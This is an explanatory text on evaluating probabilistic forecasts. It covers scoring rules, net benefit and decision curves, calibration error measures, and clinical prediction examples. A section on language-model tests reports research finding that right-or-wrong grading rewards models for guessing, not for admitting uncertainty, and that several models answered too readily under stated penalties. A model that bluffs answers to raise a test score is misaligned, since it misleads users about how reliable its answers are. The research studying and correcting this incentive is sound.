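Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2019), in *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning*, make a more basic objection. Economists can measure how much more someone likes oranges than apples from the gambles between them that the person accepts. If accuracy has nothing to do with anyone's preferences, we need another way to measure it. Leitgeb and Pettigrew argue that credences and truth values both lie on a scale from 0 to 1, so we can measure the distance between them. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler reply that we could also put colours and musical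 notes on such a scale, but that wouldn't make red closer to middle C than to blue.

The problem is clearest when people have beliefs about several subjects. Here are three people's credences in three claims, all of them true.

| | First claim | Second claim | Third claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alison | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Bill | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Carole | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/8 |

Bill is closer to the truth than Alison on two of the three claims, Carole is closer than Bill on two, and Alison is closer than Carole on two, so nobody is the most accurate if we count claims. Adding up the squared distances ranks Bill first, but it treats the three claims as equally important, and Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue that this is a judgment about importance rather than closeness to the truth. Pettigrew allows people to choose any acceptable measure. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler think this gives up the case for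 purely epistemic value, because a personal measure of inaccuracy is just a preference.

Considering one event at a time avoids the problem of comparing subjects, but we still need a numerical scale, because checking whether a score is proper requires weighing what a change in credence gains if it rains against what it loses if it stays dry. The umbrella carrier's payoffs provide that scale.

Horowitz (2026), in *Guesswork*, tries to explain accuracy without a numerical scale. On this account, credences are accurate to the extent that they support true guesses when a person has to choose between two claims. Suppose Susan has 80% credence in a true claim and Matthew has 60%. Each must guess either that the claim is true or that a coin with a 70% chance of heads will land heads. Susan guesses the claim and is right, while Matthew guesses heads and has a 30% chance of being wrong.

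The coin's bias works like an action threshold. If coins of every bias q are equally common, someone with a credence of p in a true claim guesses heads whenever q is above p, and is wrong with an average frequency of

∫ₚ¹ (1 − q) dq = (1 − p)²/2,

which is half the Brier penalty. If the claim is false, guessing it instead of heads costs p²/2 on average, also half the Brier penalty. Horowitz credits Gabrielle Kerbel with showing that such games can produce a strictly proper score. A person who wants only to guess truly can therefore arrive at one without any money at stake, although they still have to decide how common each kind of coin is. Horowitz prefers not to combine guesses into a score and regards guessing as betting with the practical side removed.

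The account has trouble with people who have very few beliefs. Tim is 80% confident of rain, Jim is 60% confident, and neither has credences about anything else. If it rains, Tim seems more accurate, but both would guess rain. Horowitz answers that we should judge a credence of 80% by the guesses it would support alongside other possible credences, even if Tim has no others. In the same way, $2 is worth more than $1 even if the vending machine has only one bottle of Coke left.

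### When truth and usefulness come apart

The philosopher Stephen Stich argued that most people would, on reflection, see no value of any kind in having true beliefs. Loewer (1993) calls this claim astonishing in *The Value of Truth*. But some true beliefs seem useless or harmful, and Daoust and Côté-Bouchard use such cases against Levinstein. A very sick woman may find comfort in the false belief that she will recover. A man with ten seconds to live gains nothing by learning whether Muir Woods has an even number of giant sequoias.

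Levinstein's model excludes the sick woman's case by assuming that people don't value having particular beliefs for their own sake. That assumption makes the argument less general but does little to weaken the theory of forecasting, since a doctor can give her an honest prognosis and still care about how she will feel when she hears it.

The sequoia case is less damaging to the pragmatist's view than it looks. If no decision depends on a belief, every credence has an expected practical loss of zero, and a score that is always zero is proper, though not strictly proper. The pragmatist therefore has no reason to prefer one credence to another, but also no reason to use an improper score like the cubed one. Someone who thinks the dying man would be better off believing the truth will still feel that this misses something.

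Accuracy-first philosophers face a similar problem when gaining accuracy on some subjects means losing it on another. Suppose you could acquire accurate beliefs on a hundred subjects by becoming certain of one obvious falsehood. Your total accuracy would rise, but believing the falsehood hardly seems rational. Selim Berker objects to letting gains on some claims make up for losses on others. *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* presents a related dilemma. If rational belief aims at accuracy, accuracy-first philosophers have to give up coherence and other attractive rules in some cases. They could keep the rules in every case, but then they could no longer explain them by that aim.

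### What the payoff view needs from this dispute

The theorem about calibrated forecasts and the division of payoffs into information and miscalibration hold whether or not accuracy has value apart from its uses, because both concern what happens to people who act on forecasts. Schervish's theorem also holds, because it describes which scores add up losses from decisions and doesn't imply that accuracy has no other value.

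The dispute matters for forecasts that no one uses, and for differences between forecasts that never change a decision. Suppose everyone in a town takes precautions when the forecast chance of rain is above 25%. If it rains, forecasts of 30% and 95% give them the same payoffs, but an accuracy-first philosopher would say the 95% forecast was better.

Whether accuracy has value apart from its uses also affects how we defend a choice of score. Someone who thinks the Brier score is the correct measure of accuracy has a reason to weight all thresholds equally, including those no user has. A pragmatist would give weight to those thresholds only if they expected someone to make a decision at them. But even a committed accuracy-first philosopher could agree that a public weather service should weight its score towards the decisions people actually make, because the purpose of a weather service is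 a separate question from what makes beliefs good.

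## Choosing a performance measure when error costs are partly known

Most evaluators know roughly how bad each kind of error is for users, but not precisely enough to set a single action threshold. The ADNEX model, for example, estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which surgeons can use to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Discussions with clinicians from several countries produced plausible thresholds for advanced surgery from 5% to 40%. A surgeon who uses a 5% threshold accepts up to 19 needless advanced operations for each one on a patient with cancer, while a surgeon who uses 40% accepts up to 1.5.

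Neither accuracy nor the Brier score fits this case well. Accuracy reflects a threshold of 50%, which is outside the range, and the Brier score gives only 35% of its weight to thresholds inside it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2025) compared 32 alternatives in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, a paper written for STRATOS, an international group of statisticians. They used ADNEX's forecasts for 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer.

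### The area under the ROC curve

Medical researchers often report the *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the event happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it didn't, with a tie counting as half. The AUC is 1 if every event had a higher forecast than every non-event, and 0.5 if the forecasts don't separate them at all. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of events that a user would catch (the *sensitivity*) against the share of non-events that would cause a false alarm, for every possible threshold. The share of non-events that cause no false alarm is the *specificity*.

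Ana's 30 wet days and 70 dry days make 2,100 wet-dry pairs. The wet day has the higher forecast in 25 × 45 = 1,125 of them, and the forecasts are equal in 850. Ties count as half, so her AUC is (1,125 + 425)/2,100 = 0.74. Ben's is 0.69.

The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Ana's colleague, who says 20% where she says 50%, also has an AUC of 0.74, although the umbrella carrier earns far less by trusting the colleague. ADNEX has an AUC of 0.91. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although even a woman almost certain to have cancer would then get a forecast below 1% and no advanced surgery.

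For calibrated forecasts, the AUC does have a meaning in terms of decisions, but an odd one. Let R(q) be the average loss, per unit of stake, of users with threshold q:

R(q) = q × (share of false positives) + (1 − q) × (share of false negatives).

A false positive is a case in which the user acts needlessly, and a false negative is one in which the user fails to act and the event happens. Both shares are out of all cases. Write π for the base rate. The statistician David Hand showed in 2009 that

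AUC = 1 − (average of R(q)) / (2π(1 − π)),

where the thresholds q in the average are *the forecaster's own forecasts*. Half of Ana's forecasts are 10% and half are 50%. Users with those thresholds lose 0.07 and 0.15 a day, an average of 0.11, and 1 − 0.11/0.42 = 0.74. Ben's AUC comes from users with thresholds of 20% and 70%. So comparing Ana's AUC with Ben's means comparing losses for two different sets of users, and nobody chose either set for its relevance. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, repeat Hand's objection that this lets a model's scores determine how much a missed cancer counts.

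### Net benefit and the decision curve

*Net benefit* starts from the user's threshold instead. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced it in 2006 for medical models. Compare a user who acts when the forecast exceeds q with one who never acts. Each true positive, a case in which the user acts and the event happens, brings a gain. Each false positive brings a loss. The threshold fixes the ratio of the two, because a user who is indifferent at probability q must have

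q × gain = (1 − q) × loss.

If we count the gain from one true positive as 1, the loss from one false positive is q/(1 − q), and the net benefit per case is

NB(q) = (share of true positives) − (share of false positives) × q/(1 − q).

With q = 1/4, the umbrella carrier gives a false positive a third of the weight of a true positive. Ana's 50% forecasts lead to 25 true positives and 25 false positives in 100 days, so her net benefit is 0.25 − 0.25/3 = 0.167. The carrier's payoffs give the same figure. Following Ana earns 50 more over the 100 days than never carrying the umbrella, or 0.5 per day, and dividing by the 3 that each true positive is worth gives 0.167.

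A *decision curve* plots net benefit against the threshold, alongside the net benefit of always acting and of never acting. These are some points on Ana's and Ben's curves.

| Threshold | 15% | 25% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.206 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.176 | 0.120 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Always act | 0.176 | 0.067 | −0.167 | −0.750 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An evaluator who knows only that the users' thresholds lie between 15% and 35% can recommend Ana, because her curve is higher throughout that range. If the range is 15% to 60%, it includes the point where the curves cross, at about 37%, so the evaluator has to find out more about the users or take some kind of average.

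The graph clearly favors using ADNEX, which Van Calster and colleagues found did better than both treating everyone and treating no one at every threshold from 5% to 40%. At a threshold of 10%, the model put 578 women at high risk, 414 of whom had cancer, so its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894)/9 = 0.443. Giving every woman advanced surgery would have had a net benefit of 0.428. Compared with that policy, the model would have spared 296 women needless advanced surgery but missed 20 cancers. At this threshold one missed cancer counts as much as nine needless operations, so the 20 missed cancers count as much as 180 needless operations, fewer than the 296 avoided.

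### A case where the Brier score picks the worse test

In 2017, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers argued that the Brier score is a poor guide to whether a test will help patients. They compared tests for a disease that 20% of patients have. Here are the results of two of those tests for 1,000 patients.

| | Sensitive test | Specific test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 50% |
| Specificity | 50% | 95% |
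| Cases found, out of 200 | 190 | 100 |
| False alarms, out of 800 | 400 | 40 |
| AUC | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Net benefit at a 5% threshold | 0.169 | 0.098 |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.146 | 0.096 |
| Net benefit at a 20% threshold | 0.090 | 0.090 |

At a 5% threshold, a false alarm counts for 1/19 of a case found. The sensitive test has a net benefit of 0.190 − 0.400/19 = 0.169, and the specific test has 0.100 − 0.040/19 = 0.098. Treating everyone without a test would achieve 0.200 − 0.800/19 = 0.158, so doctors with this threshold would do better to treat everyone than to use the specific test. However, the specific test has a much better Brier score than the sensitive test, and the two tests have the same AUC.

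These Brier scores treat a positive result as a forecast of 100% and a negative one as a forecast of 0%. This is unfair to the sensitive test, since only 32% of the patients who test positive on it have the disease. But the specific test still scores better if we replace each result with the frequency of disease among patients with that result, at 0.117 against 0.139 for the sensitive test.

The sensitive test is better at every threshold below 20%, but the Brier score gives four fifths of its weight to higher thresholds, where the specific test is always better. These include thresholds such as 70%, which a doctor deciding on a cheap, safe follow-up for a serious disease would never use.

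Assel and colleagues also compared four models that sort patients equally well but state different risks. All four have an AUC of 0.75.

| Model | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 0.139 | 0.160 | 0.124 | 0.072 |
| Overestimates risk | 0.171 | 0.158 | 0.116 | 0.042 |
| Underestimates risk | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Severely underestimates risk | 0.176 | 0.092 | 0.037 | 0.008 |
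| Treat everyone | 0.800 | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0 |

The calibrated model is best at all three thresholds, as the theorem about best responses implies. Severe underestimation lowers the net benefit at the 5% threshold by 0.067, equivalent to missing 67 more cases per 1,000 patients, and makes the model worse than treating everyone. Overestimation does little harm at that threshold because it mainly leads doctors to treat too many people, which they consider a minor error. The model that underestimates risk has a better Brier score than the one that overestimates it, but a lower net benefit at all three thresholds.

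### Limiting the Brier score to plausible thresholds

Flores and colleagues accept the criticism but draw a different lesson from it. Net benefit and the Brier score are built from the same losses. Since the share of true positives is the base rate minus the share of false negatives, the formula for net benefit becomes

NB(q) = π − R(q)/(1 − q).

At any threshold q, the forecaster with the higher net benefit also has the lower loss R(q). The Brier score adds up 2R(q) over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so it can disagree with a decision curve only by including thresholds that the doctor doesn't care about, and leaving those out fixes the problem.

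If the plausible thresholds run from a to b, we could calculate R(q) at many points in between and add up the results. Flores and colleagues found a shortcut. Replace every forecast below a with a, and every forecast above b with b. This changes no decision that matters, because a user whose threshold is between a and b is on the same side of it as before. Then calculate the Brier score of these *clipped* forecasts, and subtract the Brier score that perfect forecasts of 0% and 100% would get after the same clipping:

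mean of (y − clip(p))² − mean of (y − clip(y))² = ∫ 2R(q) dq,

where the integral runs from a to b. (The theorem in the main text of the paper omits the factor of 2, but the proof in the appendix includes it.)

Ana and Ben tie on the ordinary Brier score, at 0.17. For thresholds from 10% to 30%, clipping lowers Ana's 50% forecasts and Ben's 70% forecasts to 30%. The clipped forecasts score 0.190 for Ana and 0.202 for Ben, and perfect forecasts would score 0.154. Subtracting the perfect score gives limited scores of 0.036 for Ana and 0.048 for Ben, so Ana is better for these users. For thresholds from 50% to 70%, Ben is better, with a limited score of 0.040 to Ana's 0.048.

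The limited score is proper but not strictly proper. With a range of 5% to 20%, it gives forecasters no reason to distinguish a risk of 30% from one of 90%.

Flores and colleagues applied the score to Assel's tests with a range of 5% to 20%. The score divided by the width of the range was 0.12 for the sensitive test and 0.18 for the specific one, which ranks the two tests in the same order as net benefit. Across all eight tests and strategies, the ranking was almost the same as the ranking by net benefit at 5%. The exception was treating everyone, which does well at 5% and badly at 20%.

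However, their simulation didn't exactly reproduce Assel's four models. At the 20% threshold, the model they label well calibrated has a lower net benefit (0.05) than the one that underestimates risk (0.06). That can't happen if both models rank patients in the same order and the first is calibrated. The two tests with yes/no results are better evidence because anyone can check them by hand.

A further example uses real data on breast cancer. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk is high enough, but sources differ on whether the threshold should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four models, one of which they had trained with a 2% threshold in mind. That model had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. But it had the best limited score between 1.66% and 3%, 0.000545 against 0.000662. An evaluator who looked only at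 the ordinary score would have rejected the most useful model for the decision.

Sometimes the base rate is uncertain too, because a hospital may see a higher or lower proportion of cases than the one that supplied the data. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, propose a version of the log score that averages over a plausible range of base rates and allows for unequal error costs.

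### Averaging over users with different thresholds

Whether to average the decision curve over the plausible range of thresholds depends on why the thresholds differ. Net benefit counts every true positive as 1 whatever the threshold, so a patient with a threshold of 5% and one with a threshold of 40% gain equally from a treatment they need. The Brier score instead keeps the stake (the sum of the two losses) the same for everyone, so a correct treatment is worth 0.95 to the first patient and 0.60 to the second.

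Flores and colleagues think the second assumption usually makes more sense. In prostate cancer screening, patients may agree about the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are. A patient who minds the side effects more has a higher threshold and gains less from a treatment that works, because it still has side effects. This is the cost-loss model with the same L for everyone and a C that varies from patient to patient.

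Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, are more cautious. Suppose doctors use one model of heart disease risk to decide on two programmes, one offering advice on diet and exercise and the other adding a statin. The combined programme has a higher threshold because it costs more and has more side effects. It also prevents more disease, which makes the stake larger. Assuming equal stakes would therefore be wrong unless the statin did nothing. Net benefit's assumption can fit two osteoporosis drugs if the extra effect of the better one exactly offsets its extra cost. Millard and colleagues conclude that evaluators who want an average should work out the error costs for their own case. In an earlier version, *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts*, Millard and Flach (2025) claimed without this qualification that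 differences in Brier loss are comparable across thresholds.

The choice of which measure to average matters less when the range of thresholds is narrow. Averaging net benefit instead of R(q) multiplies the weight on each threshold q by 1/(1 − q). This factor rises from 1.05 to only 1.25 between thresholds of 5% and 20%, but to 10 if the range extends to 90%.

Millard and colleagues also suggest drawing a second decision curve, which shows the net benefit the same model would have after perfect recalibration. In their simulated example, the gap between the two curves was large at thresholds from 10% to 60%.

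### Matching the measure to the decision

Flores and colleagues sort the common measures by two questions: does the evaluator know the threshold, and can the user decide each case separately?

| | Each case decided separately | Fixed number of places |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold known | Net benefit (or accuracy, if the threshold is 50%) | Share of events among the top K cases |
| Threshold uncertain | Brier score or log score, limited to a range if possible | AUC |

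The right-hand column covers users such as a hospital with K intensive-care beds. If it must fill exactly K beds, every additional true positive means one fewer false positive and one fewer false negative. The hospital therefore minimizes its total loss by maximizing true positives, whatever the error costs are. It needs to know only which patients are at highest risk, so it doesn't matter if the stated probabilities are all too low. When the number of beds varies, it makes sense to use a measure of the whole risk ordering, such as the AUC.

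Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Among papers with yes/no classifiers, 56% at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and 61% at FAccT, a conference on fairness, reported accuracy. At CHIL, a conference on health, 79% reported the AUC and 34% accuracy. Fewer than 15% of papers used a proper score such as the Brier score. These percentages are approximate because the researchers checked only a few papers by hand. A second language model classified the overwhelming majority of the papers as concerning cases that users could decide separately. If that classification is right, most of the papers used a measure from the wrong cell of the table.

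The STRATOS review checks whether each of its 32 measures is proper and whether it either describes the forecasts purely statistically or takes error costs into account correctly. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, 14 meet one, and only the F1 score meets neither. The F1 score combines the share of positive calls that are right with the share of events caught, and it does not directly count the people whom a model correctly leaves untreated.

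Accuracy fails the first test at any threshold other than 50%. Suppose a doctor treats patients whose risk is above 10%, and an evaluator counts how often that decision matches the outcome. For patients with a true risk of 30%, a correct forecast leads to treatment and is counted as right 30% of the time, while a false forecast of 5% leads to no treatment and is counted as right 70% of the time. The same problem appeared with ADNEX, in a dataset with 23% more cancers than its forecasts added up to. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated it, every strictly proper measure improved, but accuracy and F1 at the 10% threshold got worse.

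Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting the AUC, a graph of observed frequencies against forecasts, net benefit with a decision curve, and the distribution of forecasts for patients with and without the disease. They say the AUC describes how well a model separates patients, but no AUC is high enough to make a model useful. Flores and colleagues object that an AUC and a calibration error are on different scales, so a reader can't tell whether a gain in one makes up for a loss in the other. The Brier score can express both as losses on a single scale, but that scale depends on a choice of thresholds. Researchers who don't know who will use their model may therefore reasonably prefer to report the parts separately. To decide whether doctors should use the model, both groups would look at losses over the plausible thresholds.

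### Language-model tests with stated penalties

Tests of language models raise the same problem. An unsure model can guess or say "I don't know", and which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of ten widely used tests graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a wrong guess scores no worse than "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty.

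They proposed telling the model a confidence target t along with the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). A model with a probability p of being right expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering. This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So answering pays exactly when the model's confidence exceeds the target.

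| Target t | 0 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

The average score on such a test is the net benefit at threshold t, where answering is the action, a right answer is a true positive, and a wrong answer is a false positive. Ordinary accuracy on these tests is the net benefit at a threshold of zero, so it suits only a user who loses nothing from a wrong answer.

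Someone still has to choose the target t. Kalai and colleagues would ideally set the penalty by the harm an error does, but they consider this impractical because the harm varies with the question and the user. Announcing the target makes the grading fair even if the target is arbitrary, and one model can do well at several targets if it adjusts its answers. If the target is secret, a cautious model will score better than a bold one at high values of t and worse at low values.

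A later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tried this on four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and announced each of the four targets in the table. The models responded "I don't know" more often when the target was higher, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a target of 90% means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right.

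The experiment also tested a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice and says "I don't know" if the two answers disagree. On the ordinary test, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high accuracy score would have had a reason not to use it. With the scoring stated in the question, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty. (At a penalty of zero, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

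The instructions in this experiment gave the same incentive in another form: 1 point for a right answer, t points for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. This version keeps the stake constant, as the Brier score does. Suppose the targets are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a model answers whenever its confidence exceeds the target. It then loses, on average, half the Brier penalty relative to a model that answers whenever it would be right and otherwise says "I don't know". The calculation is the same as in the guessing game with biased coins. A test with many announced targets can therefore grade a model's confidence without asking it to state a probability.

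Several school and university entrance exams penalized wrong answers before 2025, as did some specialized tests of language models. By 2026 at least one test of language models used a "net score" of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which corresponds to a fixed target of 50%. But Kalai and colleagues found that the great majority of popular tests graded answers only as right or wrong.

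*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 27B, when given no target confidence level, tended to answer when its confidence was at least about 39%. A user who shared that threshold would consider a wrong answer only about 0.6 times as bad as a right answer is good. The model abstained more often when given a higher target.

Developers can also use the scoring rule as a reward in training. One method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, trains a model on randomly chosen targets with the rewards that Kalai and colleagues proposed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) argues that a model learns little from the size of these rewards about how to treat one target differently from another. The paper instead varies the targets on a schedule during training, and it reports that a single model learned to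 answer more or less readily depending on the target in the prompt.

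## Measuring miscalibration by the payoff it loses

The Brier score and net benefit depend both on how much a forecaster knows and on whether users can take the stated numbers at face value. To judge the numbers alone, most researchers use the expected calibration error:

ECE = mean of |p − p̂|.

This average ignores what the gaps do to anyone's decisions. It also has two faults as a statistic.

### Two faults of the expected calibration error

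Suppose it rains on half the days. A forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated, so the ECE is 0. If the forecaster instead says 49% on the dry days and 51% on the wet ones, each forecast is one percentage point closer to the outcome, but the ECE rises to 0.49. In general, forecasts of 1/2 − ε on dry days and 1/2 + ε on wet days give an ECE of 1/2 − ε, so a smaller change produces a bigger jump. Gopalan and Hu ask whether anyone should worry about a high ECE when a tiny change to the forecasts might bring it down to zero.

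The other fault is that ECE is hard to estimate, because we need the observed frequency p̂ for every forecast value. The earlier forecaster, whose numbers lie anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3 and always equal the true chance, has a true ECE of 0. But if no forecast ever repeats, each observed frequency is either 0 or 1, and the ECE calculated from the record is about 0.48, however many days we collect.

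The usual remedy is to group the forecasts into bins and compare the average forecast in each bin with the frequency in that bin. The ECE then depends on the choice of bins. With ten equal bins, the boundary at 50% separates the 49% forecasts from the 51% ones, and the ECE is 0.49. With eleven, both fall into the middle bin, where the average forecast and the frequency are both 50%, and the ECE is 0. Gopalan and Hu note that the ECE keeps jumping like this as the number of bins alternates between even and odd.

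### Calibration decision loss

For a single decision task, the mean of d(p̂, p) measures the harm from miscalibration. It is the average payoff a user loses by trusting the forecasts instead of their recalibrated version. Hu and Wu define the *calibration decision loss* (CDL) as the largest such loss across all decision tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1. Without a limit on payoffs there would be no largest loss, since multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies the loss by ten. The umbrella carrier's payoffs run from −3 to 0, so we divide the carrier's losses by 3 before comparing them with the CDL.

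Ana's colleague says 20% where Ana says 50%. By trusting the colleague, the carrier loses 50 over 100 days, or 0.5 a day, which is 0.167 on the 0-to-1 scale. The worst-off user has a threshold just above 20% and loses almost 0.188, so the CDL is 0.188. The ECE is 0.15.

The yes/no caller loses nothing by relying on forecaster A, who says 40% when the frequency is 20% and 60% when it is 80%, but other users can lose. Suppose a user can call "yes", call "no", or take a safe option whose payoff is always slightly more than 0.6. When A says 40%, calling "no" seems to be worth 0.6, so the user takes the safe option, although the average payoff from calling "no" would have been 0.8. When A says 60%, the user passes up "yes" for the same reason. This user loses almost 0.2 a day on average, and no user with payoffs between 0 and 1 can lose more than 0.2, so A's CDL is 0.2, the same as the ECE.

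### Why two actions are nearly enough

To find the CDL, we can look at one threshold at a time, even though it covers every possible decision task, including those with thousands of actions. This works because a user with many actions has the same losses as several users with two actions each, like the walker choosing between a raincoat and an umbrella.

A user with threshold q loses |p̂ − q| per unit of stake on days when q lies between p and p̂. Let L(q) be the average of this loss over all days, counting the other days as zero. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the wrong action loses a user at most 1 when it rains and at most 1 when it stays dry. The user's stakes therefore add up to at most 2, however many thresholds the user has, so the user loses on average at most twice the largest value of L(q).

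In the other direction, a user with a single threshold q can have a stake as large as 1/max(q, 1 − q), which is at least 1. So some two-action user loses at least the largest value of L(q). The CDL therefore lies between that value and twice that value, so we can find it to within a factor of two by varying a single threshold from 0 to 1.

For forecaster A, L(q) reaches 0.1 at a threshold just below 40%. A two-action user with that threshold can have a stake of 1/0.6, and then loses 0.167. The user with the safe option has thresholds near 40% and 60%, with stakes that add up to 2, so loses 0.2. Hu and Wu also show that linear programming can compute the exact CDL of a list of forecasts in a reasonable time.

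### How CDL compares with ECE

Hu and Wu's main comparison between the two measures is

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

The upper bound follows from the argument about thresholds. On any day when q lies between p and p̂, |p̂ − q| is at most |p̂ − p|. L(q) therefore can't exceed the ECE, and no user loses more than twice L(q).

The lower bound comes from the number-naming task, where a user who trusts the forecasts loses the mean of (p − p̂)². Payoffs in that task lie between 0 and 1, so the CDL is at least as large as this loss. The ECE is the mean of |p − p̂|, and its square is never more than the mean of (p − p̂)², so the CDL is also at least ECE².

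If the ECE is 0.05, the CDL could be anything from 0.0025 to 0.1. Gopalan and Hu give an example for each end of this range. A forecaster who says 50% every day, when it rains on 55% of days, has a CDL of 0.1. The CDL is close to 0.0025 if the forecasts are spread evenly from 5% to 100% and each is 5 percentage points too high.

| | Always 50% | Spread from 5% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of rain | 55% | 5 points below the forecast |
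| ECE | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Part of the Brier score lost to miscalibration | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| CDL | 0.10 | about 0.0026 |

Someone who uses the constant forecast to predict "yes" or "no" each day, and says "no" unless the forecast chance of rain is above 50%, is right on 45% of days. Always saying "yes" would have been right on 55%, so the loss is 0.10. If the forecast is off by ε instead of 5 points, the loss is 2ε.

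With the spread-out forecasts, a user whose threshold is 40% makes the wrong choice only when the forecast is between 40% and 45%, which happens on about 5% of days. On those days the true frequency is between 35% and 40%, on average 2.5 points below the threshold. L(q) is therefore about 0.0013, and no user loses more than twice that. In general, the CDL is at most ε²/(1 − ε), and the number-naming task shows that it is at least ε².

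The same average error harms users so differently because an error lowers a user's payoff only when it puts the forecast on the wrong side of that user's threshold. The constant forecaster makes the same error every day, so it always harms the same users, those with thresholds between 50% and 55%. The other forecaster's errors are spread across the whole range, so only a few of them harm any given user. If we add up the losses over all thresholds with equal weight, as the Brier score does, the two forecasters do the same amount of harm.

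CDL therefore suits a forecaster who doesn't know the users and wants to be sure that none of them loses much. It is less useful when the users are known. For example, umbrella carriers, whose threshold is 25%, lose a little to miscalibration with the spread-out forecasts and nothing with the constant forecast, even though the constant forecast's CDL is almost 40 times as large.

Measuring losses against the whole range of payoffs can also make a serious loss look small. When the Weather Channel said 0%, it rained 9% of the time. A raisin grower who could protect a crop worth L for 0.03L would lose 0.09L on average by leaving the fruit out on those days. That is 0.06L more than the cost of protection. The difference is 0.06 on CDL's scale, but it is twice what protection costs.

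### Why no record is long enough to measure CDL

CDL has both of ECE's faults. When the forecasts in the earlier example move from 50% to 49% and 51%, CDL, like ECE, jumps from 0 to 0.49, although nobody is worse off. The new forecasts separate wet days from dry ones perfectly, but users who take them at face value gain little from this.

Hartline and colleagues give an example in which the harm is real. A forecaster gives a 50.01% chance of rain on days that stay dry and 49.99% on days when it rains. Rounded to whole percentages, these forecasts are the same as a constant 50%. But a yes/no caller who acts on the unrounded forecasts is wrong every day, whereas with a constant 50% they would be right half the time. The CDL is 1, the highest possible value. A user's decision changes abruptly at the threshold, so a measure that tracks the user's loss has to change abruptly too.

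CDL is hard to estimate because two worlds with very different CDLs can produce records that look alike. Suppose no forecast ever repeats. In the first world, rain is a matter of chance, and each forecast is the true probability. In the second, a hidden list fixes whether it rains for every possible forecast, down to the last decimal place, and assigns rain to about 40% of the forecasts close to 40%, for example. The CDL is 0 in the first world but large in the second, because anyone who had the list would know the weather every day.

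Bairaktari and colleagues formalize this difficulty as an impossibility result. They call a measure *actionable* if it limits what users can lose, and *testable* if we can estimate it well from a finite record. No measure can both limit the loss of every user who acts on the exact forecast and approach zero as a calibrated forecaster's record grows.

In the world of the list, though, nobody could have learned the list from a record without repeats, so no real user could have avoided the loss. This suggests a measure could leave out such losses and still be useful. Researchers have tried to exclude them by limiting the corrections that users might regret not making, or by having users blur the forecasts before acting on them.

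### Smooth calibration

We can also define ECE by giving each forecast value p a weight w(p) between −1 and 1 and averaging w(p) × (y − p) over all days. The ECE is the highest possible average, which we get by giving a weight of 1 to every forecast value that is too low on average and −1 to every one that is too high. The *smooth calibration error*, which Sham Kakade and Dean Foster introduced, is the highest average when the weights of two forecasts can differ by no more than the forecasts themselves do.

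For forecasts of 49.99% and 50.01%, the weights can differ by at most 0.0002, so the two errors almost cancel and the smooth error is only about 0.0001. Moving both forecasts to 50% would make them calibrated, and the average change would also be about 0.0001. The smooth error is always within a factor of two of the average change needed for calibration. The smooth error is also easy to estimate, because the sampling error in a record of T forecasts shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many forecasts.

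But people who act on the exact forecasts can still make bad decisions when the smooth calibration error is small. In this example the error is 0.0001, yet the person making yes/no calls is wrong every day.

Hartline and colleagues help such users by adding random noise to the forecasts. If the noise moves each forecast by up to one percentage point in either direction, the caller sees a number above 50% on about half of the dry days and half of the wet ones. The caller is right 49.5% of the time, almost as often as with a constant forecast of 50%.

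Adding noise of size s makes the forecasts wrong by up to about s. If the original forecasts were a distance ε from calibrated ones, the noise hides that difference in all but about ε/s of cases. The combined harm, roughly s + ε/s, is smallest when s = √ε. Hartline and colleagues prove that the right noise reduces both the ECE and the CDL to a multiple of √ε, and that no other way of adjusting the forecasts can guarantee a smaller order.

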